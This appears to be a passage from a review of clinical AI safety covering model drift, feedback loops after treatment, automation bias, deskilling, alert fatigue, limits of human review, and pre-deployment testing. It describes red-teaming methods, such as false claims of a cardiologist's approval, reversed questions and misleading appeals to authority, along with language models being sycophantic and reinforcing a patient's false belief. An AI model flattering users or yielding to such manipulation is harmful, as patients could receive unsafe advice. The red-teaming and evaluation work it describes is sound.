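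Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, but outside researchers found 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations, according to Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations.

Part of the problem was that the model drew on clinicians' actions, such as giving antibiotics. Yang and colleagues cite another test in which the AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It dropped to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. The model had mostly been detecting patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis.

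The low scores in this case do not prove that the model got worse, though people often cite it as an example of drift. Epic's own figures came from different hospitals, and the model may have worked poorly at the low-scoring ones from the first day. To tell whether a model has got worse or never worked well, a hospital needs its own measurements from the time of launch.

In November 2022, Epic released version 2, a version of its sepsis model that hospitals tune on their own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that version 2 uses a newer definition of sepsis. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues kept version 1 running silently for comparison. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Version 2's AUROC was nearly as high, at 0.80 to 0.90, for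 predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

### How often performance declines

Running one model on patients from different years gives better evidence of decline. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model for intensive care this way, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in its original period.

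Other systems have held up well. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* followed a system that detects self-harm from emergency department notes. Its developers built and tested it on notes from 2012 to 2017, then ran it on notes from the same hospital for the next four years. Sensitivity fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and the other measures stayed about the same. Performance varied somewhat within those four years, including a dip in sensitivity in the first half of 2020. Guan and colleagues also describe models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals. These stayed effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually.

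The widely quoted figure that 91% of models degrade over time comes from a study by Vela and colleagues of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade, and calls decline a potential risk that is neither universal nor inevitable. The figure counts how many combinations got worse, which is little evidence of whether the loss was large enough to harm anyone.

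### Changes to the system itself

Developers and hospitals also change the software, usually to improve it, for example by retraining a model on recent patients. Retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets better at common new cases but loses some of its ability on older or rarer ones. An average score may not reveal that loss.

Broader updates can also improve a system overall while making it worse on some cases. In the Transpara comparison by Larsen and colleagues, the newer version had a higher AUROC for cancers found at screening (0.976 against 0.949), but 11 of these cancers no longer received the top score. Ten of the 11 were invasive, and six of those ten were grade 3, the fastest-growing kind. By comparison, about 24% of all invasive cancers found at screening were grade 3. Eleven cancers are too few to establish a pattern, but a hospital would want to know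 about them before accepting the update.

A language-model system's behaviour can change without retraining, because it also depends on the prompt. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* tested GPT-4 on deciding, from records of phone calls with patients in a clinical trial, whether each of five outcomes had occurred. Its overall agreement with the reference judgements was 87.6% with a plain instruction and 86.0% with a version of the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The difference is small, but many people would have expected asking for reasoning to help.

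Many systems also look up information in a set of documents, such as treatment guidelines, before they answer. Updating those documents may not be enough to keep the system's advice current. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations. They gave the models the updated guidance and checked whether each one recognised the revision and whether its advice fully reflected it. A small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. Even the strongest model had a gap of 20 percentage points between the two measures.

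Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised evidence. It repeated outdated content less and gave more clinically correct answers, but it did not fully incorporate the revised evidence significantly more often. In the heart-failure assistant, the same fault might produce a suggestion that cites the new guideline but keeps the old maximum dose. A nurse who saw the citation could easily assume the dose was up to date.

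### When a supplier replaces the foundation model

The small company behind the heart-failure assistant does not control its foundation model. The supplier can change that model, sometimes without renaming it. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) notes that "GPT-4" referred to several successive versions that behaved differently. Between March and June 2023, its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Suppliers can also change the hidden instructions in their chat products. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* describes a period when OpenAI's GPT-4o became overly agreeable in the chat product, but not in the version that developers reach through a programming interface. Such a chatbot might have agreed with a patient who suggested a wrong diagnosis.

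Several researchers have tested AI systems on the same medical task months apart and found different results. In the trial of phone interviews, GPT-4's agreement, sensitivity and specificity all differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making* tested three chatbots on 12 scenarios about thyroid nodules and thyroid cancer in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four. Some of the new answers were closer to the guidelines and others were further away.

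Results can also move in opposite directions within one subject. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* reports that ChatGPT-4 answered 47 of 51 yes-or-no questions correctly at first and 50 after 180 days, while its multiple-choice score fell below its starting level. Other changes have been clear improvements. On four difficult cancer cases, the average score for GPT-4o's treatment recommendations rose from 0.5 in August 2024 to 0.88 a year later, according to *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*.

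Most of these studies are small, and a changed answer in them does not prove that the model changed, because a language model can give different answers to the same question on the same day. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam after several months. It is impossible to tell how much of that was drift without knowing how many answers would have changed on an immediate repeat. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends asking each question several times and using a locked version of the model.

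Evidence on newer models is more limited. *IatroBench* (2026) compared the answers models gave laypeople and physicians. GPT-4o did worse for laypeople, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worse for physicians because they sometimes returned no answer. The samples were too small for firm conclusions. If the pattern is real, an update can move a fault from one group of users to another, and a hospital that tested only the answers given to the first group would conclude that the update had fixed the fault.

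A locked version protects a product from sudden changes only while the supplier continues to offer it. A hospital can avoid that dependence by running an open model on its own computers. Either way, a frozen model's medical knowledge becomes outdated. The company behind the heart-failure assistant would eventually have to replace its foundation model, and the earlier test results would apply only to the old model.

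### When successful treatment misleads the model

Suppose a model correctly identifies a group of patients with a 30% risk of kidney failure. Its alert leads doctors to give a treatment that halves the risk, so the records show kidney failure in 15% of the group. The model now appears to overstate the risk, although its prediction was right for untreated patients. If the developer retrains it on these records, the new version will predict a 15% risk for similar patients. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, these patients will not get the treatment, and their actual risk will be 30%.

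The next retraining would then restore the 30% prediction, and the cycle would begin again. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out the mathematics of this process. Let ρₑ be the risk that version e of the model gives to a certain type of patient, and let h(ρ) be how often the outcome occurs once doctors have responded to a score of ρ. If each new version fits the latest records perfectly, then:

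ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ)

Higher scores lead to more treatment, so h falls as ρ rises. Exactly one score, z, satisfies h(z) = z. If doctors respond sharply to changes in the score, so that the slope of h at z is −1 or steeper, the predictions end up alternating between two values. If doctors respond more gradually, the predictions can settle at z.

Patients can be worse off once the predictions settle. Suppose doctors treat more intensively as the score rises, so that h(ρ) = 0.30 − 0.5ρ. Successive versions would predict 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and eventually settle at 20%. The model would then match the records perfectly, but 20% of these patients would have kidney failure, compared with 15% when doctors used the first version. Liley and colleagues also proved that a more accurate way of fitting the model can lead to worse performance in use.

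Researchers at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan simulated the effect with records from 130,000 critical care admissions, as Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations:

- A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
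- A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if a kidney-injury model was already in use. Preventing kidney injury also prevented some deaths, which altered the data that the new model learned from.
- When hospitals used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These losses are simulated. In a real hospital, the size of the effect would depend on how often doctors acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked.

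The conditions for the effect occur in practice. In Scotland, GPs could already see and act on scores from the existing version of SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions, when researchers developed a new version. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes this as a practical problem in introducing the new version.

The effect also makes performance figures hard to interpret. According to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, the more a model improves patients' outcomes, the more its measured performance understates its real accuracy. AUROC can therefore fall because a model is helping patients, or stay steady while the model harms them, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues.

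*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates how a feedback loop can cause harm. A model predicts that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient does not receive it and dies, so the prediction appears correct. Retraining the model on such deaths further lowers the predicted survival of similar patients.

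Alerts can also distort the records by changing which patients count as cases. In the Epic study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so create the case it appeared to predict. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, though sepsis rates at the four sites did not change significantly after version 2 arrived.

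One remedy is a hold-out group, a set of patients for whom the model produces no visible output. Their records show what happens under ordinary care, so developers can use them to check and retrain the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe retraining needs up-to-date data of this kind. But patients in the group may miss a warning that would have helped them. In the heart-failure example, the hospital would have to withhold the assistant's daily suggestions for some patients. That is easy to justify while nobody knows whether the assistant works, but much harder once there is good evidence that it does.

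## How do clinicians and patients change as they use the system?

The people who use a clinical AI system can change even if its software and data stay the same. Clinicians may begin to accept its mistakes (automation bias), lose skill at working without it (deskilling) or stop responding to its warnings (alert fatigue). Patients who talk to a system for months may come to depend on it, and a mistake from an early conversation may affect all the later ones.

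### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led the user to reject it. It can develop from reasonable behaviour. Checking a suggestion takes time, and a clinician who has checked a hundred correct ones may conclude that the time was wasted.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

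| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment used a fictional product with a far higher error rate than tools in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. It therefore shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic. A real tool makes fewer bad suggestions, but its users also have more reason to trust each suggestion.

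Clinicians can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

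Part of the problem may have little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

### Can training or better design prevent it?

The randomised evidence leaves it uncertain how well training protects doctors against automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored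 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free suggestions. The adjusted difference was 14 points.

Trained doctors were therefore still vulnerable to wrong advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of correct advice instead of the harm of wrong advice.

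A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a change to the display. Seventy-two doctors trained to use AI received suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating, which averaged the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the data are compatible with a gain of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light may have made doctors more careful, or only shown them which suggestions were doubtful. In the latter case, it would fail whenever the three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

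The format of an AI's explanation also affects how doctors use its advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when the AI showed step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Clinical knowledge offers some protection against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had about a tenth the odds of showing this bias that less-trained residents had. The simulation was small and used written case descriptions. In the mammogram experiment, experience helped much less.

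Users can also learn that a tool is unreliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which covers automation in general, cites an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they caught fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

Clinicians sometimes trust these tools too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten. In other studies, clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust after seeing an error even though the tool was performing as expected. Doctors may also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A course that only made clinicians more suspicious could protect patients from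 wrong suggestions but also lead clinicians to reject correct ones.

### Deskilling and the colonoscopy studies

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided skill after a period of working with a tool. It matters when the tool breaks down, misses something or is not available in the clinician's next job.

Much of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors with a higher adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, prevent more cancers. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks may search less thoroughly. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on.

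*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it on some days and switched it off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The estimated fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and the rate fell at all four centres.

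The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the study had no data on how long each inspection took. The later patients were also slightly younger, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. The largest falls came at the centres with the highest initial rates, which would be expected if those rates were high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after).

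Other doctors questioned what the fall meant. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested calling it "skill reallocation" instead. Doctors who leave detection to AI may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. On this view, the change is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Another letter noted that the study had not counted sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that including them might have made the effect larger. They described their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

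*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish study, and it found no deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

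| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After both groups stopped using it, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its original level. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original level, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland, the corresponding figure for adenomas was 0.69. The Norwegian results are therefore consistent with a modest loss, but probably not with one as large as in Poland.

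Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish result might then reflect a temporary habit of paying less attention rather than a lasting loss of skill. A temporary effect still matters for safety, because if a hospital's AI fails one morning, its doctors will have to work without a tool they used the day before, much like the Polish doctors.

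The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors were also still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced and the best detectors improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called its result reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work, but it covered only six doctors.

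If AI weakens doctors' unaided work, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without it will overstate its benefit. In the Polish study, after the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI appeared to add about 3 points. But before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4%, about 3 points more than they later found with AI, although that difference was not statistically significant.

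Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it, to preserve clinicians' unaided skill. In the heart-failure clinic, nurses could sometimes choose a dose before seeing the assistant's suggestion. That would also help newly hired nurses, who might otherwise never learn to choose one themselves.

### Alert fatigue

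Alert fatigue occurs when staff respond less to warnings because so many are false or unimportant. Staff had good reason to respond less to the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, because about 88% of its alerts were false in an outside test, according to Sánchez.

Ignored alerts lower a system's effective sensitivity:

effective sensitivity = sensitivity × share of correct alerts that staff act on

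In the earlier example, a model with a sensitivity of 60% raised correct alerts for 24 of 40 patients with sepsis. If staff ignored half of those alerts, they would respond to only 12 of the 40 cases. The effective sensitivity would then be 30%, although a test of the model alone would still give 60%.

People also become worse at recognising something when it is rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. A nurse faces a similar task when about one alert in eight is correct, although the students were not responding to alerts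 and the experiment did not measure weariness over months.

Even a tool that doctors find useful can tire them. Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found the colonoscopy tool's sound disturbing and that its false markings could be exhausting.

### Why checking every output becomes a weaker safeguard

Hospitals often address safety concerns by having a clinician check every output. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 US developers, clinicians and researchers for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) and concluded that healthcare agents operate under near-total human oversight. The heart-failure assistant would start the same way, with a nurse approving each dose change.

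The protection depends on the nurse's catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that the nurse detects. If N is the number of suggestions, e is the AI's error rate and c is the catch rate, then:

errors reaching patients = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 suggestions a year and 2% are wrong. A nurse who catches 90% of the 200 errors lets 20 through. If the nurse catches 60%, 80 get through.

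| Wrong suggestions per 10,000 | Errors reaching patients at a 90% catch rate | At 60% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 80 | 140 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 35 |

A more accurate AI can therefore leave patients worse off. If the company halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, but the nurse becomes less vigilant and catches 60% of errors instead of 90%, the number of errors reaching patients doubles from 20 to 40. With the nurse catching only 60%, the error rate would have to fall to 0.5% to keep that number at 20.

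Clinicians will probably catch a somewhat smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. A nurse who checks 40 suggestions a day would see a wrong one on most days at an error rate of 2%, but only about once a week at 0.5%. The prevalence effect makes rare errors easier to miss. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, which reviews research mainly on pilots, cites several studies in which people could not sustain attention for hours while watching for rare events. The easiest errors may also disappear first, leaving the nurse with the ones that look most plausible. Counting how often the nurse overrules the assistant would not show whether the nurse is missing more errors, since a low number could mean either few errors or little attention.

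A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic. In a study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers planted (cited in Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). At a 30% catch rate, 140 of the assistant's 200 errors would reach patients.

Adding reviewers does not always help. In the blood-cell experiment, a majority vote of seven students missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than one student did on average, because most students tended to make the same mistake. If any one reviewer could stop a suggestion by objecting, the group should catch more errors, but it would also stop more correct suggestions.

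A second AI can also miss errors, especially omissions. Fox and colleagues tested whether language models could find errors in clinical notes by comparing the notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models scored the faulty note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when someone had added or altered a fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would achieve 50%. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note worked better, but the best such method still detected only 37% of notes with omissions. Omissions are also hard for the nurse to notice, because a neatly worded dose suggestion does not show whether the assistant asked about vomiting.

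Planted errors might help keep reviewers alert. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had people label blood-cell images, some of which came with feedback on the right answer. Only 20% of the images without feedback were cancerous, and people missed fewer of these cancerous images when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. By analogy, a hospital could slip known errors into the nurse's queue, point out any the nurse missed, and make sure none reached a patient. If the planted errors resembled the AI's real mistakes, the hospital could also use them to estimate what share of real mistakes the nurse catches.

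### Harms that build up over many conversations

A nurse who checks dose changes may not read the conversations behind them, and even a reviewer who read every message could miss harm that builds up over several of them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that individually acceptable replies can add up to harm. The paper is about conversational AI in general, but the same problem could arise with the heart-failure assistant.

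Suppose a patient gains 0.4 kg a day, and the assistant compares each weight only with the previous day's. Every morning it detects a small change, suggests keeping the dose and offers to check again the next day. After a week the patient has gained 2.8 kg, probably mostly fluid. Before using the assistant, the patient might have called the clinic on the fourth day. But as the daily checks come to feel like medical supervision, the patient relies on them and waits, which delays care even though each reply looked reasonable.

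The assistant's advice can also become more directive. In the first week, it might explain the options and suggest discussing them with the nurse. If the patient keeps asking it to decide, by the third month it may be telling the patient what to do. Li and colleagues point out that a request for information can become more persuasive once trust has developed, and instructions may too.

If the assistant has a memory, an early mistake can persist. Suppose a patient's scale first stood on carpet and read 2 kg too low, and the assistant stored that reading as the patient's normal weight. When the patient moves the scale to a hard floor, the assistant records a sudden gain of 2 kg and suggests more diuretic. The new reading is accurate and the suggestion follows from the stored weight, so a nurse who saw only the two weights might well approve it.

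Language models also tend to agree with their users (sycophancy). If a patient blames breathlessness on a cold, an assistant might tell them each morning that a cold could explain it. Li and colleagues describe how an assistant could learn which explanations a user accepts and offer increasingly tailored reassurance. The patient's false belief would grow stronger, even though no single reply was clearly false.

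Li and colleagues present these mechanisms as hypotheses to test, not as proof that repeated use is harmful. Repeated use can also help people learn or manage a difficult task. They cite research in which people felt less lonely just after using AI companions, but it lasted only a week, which is too short to show whether someone with heart failure would start to delay seeking help.

Few evaluations of AI agents measure behaviour over time. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers published between January 2023 and April 2025. Technical performance featured in 83% of them, but only 5% included any assessment over time. The review covered several industries, not only healthcare, and companies may have unpublished results. Even large studies of patients can be brief for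 each participant. Bean and colleagues gave each of theirs at most two invented scenarios.

Longer studies would have to separate the effects of the assistant from those of the illness. Patients who are getting worse may message it more often, so heavy users could be admitted to hospital more often even if the assistant was helping them. Averages can also hide harm. If the assistant led most patients to call the clinic sooner but reassured a few who urgently needed treatment, the average delay could fall even though those few were seriously harmed.

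## What can be tested before care depends on the system?

Hospitals and developers can test a clinical AI system in several ways before patients rely on it. Adversarial testing and simulated patients use invented cases, so they put nobody at risk. Tests on past records and shadow deployment use real cases but keep the system's output away from patients. Staged release lets the output reach patients while clinicians still check it. The more realistic tests find faults that artificial ones miss, but give testers less control over which situations come up.

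### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. A tester might tell the heart-failure assistant that a cardiologist has already approved a double dose, or enter a weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) automated this process in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* and applied it to 15 language models. Their framework is called DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic). *Nature Health* published the study in July 2026, according to *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from MCML, the researchers' institute in Munich.

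In the main experiment, an attacking program started from 100 MedQA questions that a model had answered correctly. It had up to five rounds to make the model give a wrong answer. After each reply, it chose one of six tools, such as reversing the question (for example, by asking which treatment is *not* suitable) or adding a distracting story. Other experiments tested open-ended advice, privacy, bias and factual accuracy.

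| Test | Method | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MedQA) | Up to five rounds of attack | 94% |
| Open-ended cases (HealthBench) | Attacks on the six best models | 76% |
| Privacy | Direct requests for help that would break privacy law | 86% |
| Bias | One misleading sentence, such as an appeal to authority | 81% |
| Factual accuracy | Difficult questions, with no attack | 63% for proprietary models, 73% for open ones |

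OpenAI's o4-mini was the most robust model on the exam questions, but it still failed on 69% of them. Reminding the models to obey privacy law reduced the privacy failure rate only to 67%. Changing the patient's identity, way of speaking or emotional tone had less effect than the misleading sentence, but each change still biased about 24% of answers.

The attacker could keep trying, so the 94% is not the failure rate to expect in ordinary use. If each attempt independently had a 43% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would succeed would be 1 − 0.57⁵, or 94%. The real attempts were not independent, because the program learned from each reply, but the example shows how repeated attempts raise the figure. The factual questions were also unusually hard, because Pan and colleagues chose ones that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failed. The automated detector that graded the answers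 was right about 82% of the time.

Red-teaming can therefore prove that a fault exists, but it provides little evidence of how often patients will encounter it. In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, an outside red team found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's system under adversarial use, the Utah Department of Commerce reported. The state concluded, however, that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Developers still have reason to fix such faults, since a patient could trigger one by accident.

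### Simulated patients

A simulated patient is software that responds to the system under test as a patient would. It can be a language model given a written role, a set of equations, or both. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of medical agents, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) emphasise that an agent never observes a patient's condition directly and has only incomplete evidence, such as images and earlier reports. A useful simulation therefore needs separate values for the patient's true condition and for the information that reaches the system.

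Suppose the hospital wants to simulate six months with the heart-failure assistant. Its patient model could track excess fluid in kilograms (F), kidney function (K, where 1 is the patient's normal level) and adherence (A, which is 1 on days when the patient takes the tablets and 0 on other days). If D is the number of dose steps, then, with invented numbers:

F tomorrow = F today + 0.6 − (0.3 × K × A × D)

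Without the drug, this patient retains 0.6 kg of fluid a day. Each dose step removes 0.3 kg if the kidneys are working normally, so two steps keep the weight steady. A second equation would reduce K if the patient became dehydrated. The assistant would receive only the bathroom scale reading, occasional blood test results, and messages that a language model writes from the hidden values, such as "ankles a bit puffy today".

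Now suppose the patient forgets the tablets for three days and gains 1.8 kg. The assistant suggests a third dose step, and the nurse approves it. The patient then starts taking the tablets again and loses 0.3 kg a day. Unless someone reverses the increase, after two weeks the patient will be 2.4 kg below the right weight and at risk of kidney damage. A test that ended after one reply might have marked the increase as correct. The six-month simulation reveals that the assistant should have asked about missed tablets before suggesting it.

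The hospital would also plant events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for:

| Day | Planted event | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A new scale reads 2 kg too high | Ask about the scale before changing the dose |
| 45 | The patient starts taking ibuprofen, which can cause fluid retention and harm the kidneys | Tell the patient to call the clinic |
| 80 | Two days of vomiting | Do not raise the dose; tell the patient to call the clinic |
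| 110 | A blood test result fails to arrive | Do not treat the old result as current |
| 140 | Severe breathlessness at rest | Direct the patient to emergency care |

The last event would expose a gap in the design, because the assistant can tell a patient to call the clinic but not to call an ambulance.

The hospital should set the pass rules before the first run, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. For 2,000 simulated patients, the rules might be:

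- The assistant never suggests a higher dose while a patient is vomiting.
- It responds correctly on the same day to at least 99% of emergencies.
- It causes no more kidney injuries than the clinic's existing dosing rules would cause in the same simulated patients.
- It also meets these standards among patients who miss more than a fifth of their tablets.

The simulation should also include the nurse. The hospital could repeat it with a nurse who catches 90%, 60% or 30% of wrong suggestions to find out how much the result depends on the nurse's vigilance.

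### Why the patient model limits the result

A simulation can only reveal the assistant's failures in situations that the patient model produces. Suppose the model gives every patient a 5% chance of missing their tablets each day, regardless of whether they took them the day before. Only about 2% of simulated patients would then miss three days in a row at any point in six months. If real patients often stop for a week when they feel unwell, the simulation would hardly test one of the most common problems. Simulating a million patients would make the results more precise but would not correct this mismatch.

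The hospital can check the patient model against past records, for example by comparing how often weights jump or blood tests go missing. But clinicians chose the doses in those records, so the records give little information about what happens after a dose change that no clinician would have made, which is the kind of mistake an AI might make.

A language model is also an imperfect substitute for a human patient. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, simulations with a model as the patient did not predict how well people would do. A simulated patient may describe symptoms too clearly or answer every question. If the same foundation model plays both the patient and the assistant, there may be fewer misunderstandings than there would be between a person and the assistant.

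### Actors playing patients

People can play the patient instead, as they do in medical schools' practical exams. The tester gives each actor a condition, a history and perhaps some facts to mention only if asked. Actors can misread a question, lose patience or describe a symptom in an unexpected way. Since the tester knows the intended diagnosis, they can trace whether the conversation went wrong because the actor left something out or because the system ignored it. The participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment played a similar role without training, and their conversations exposed failures that had not shown up on exam questions.

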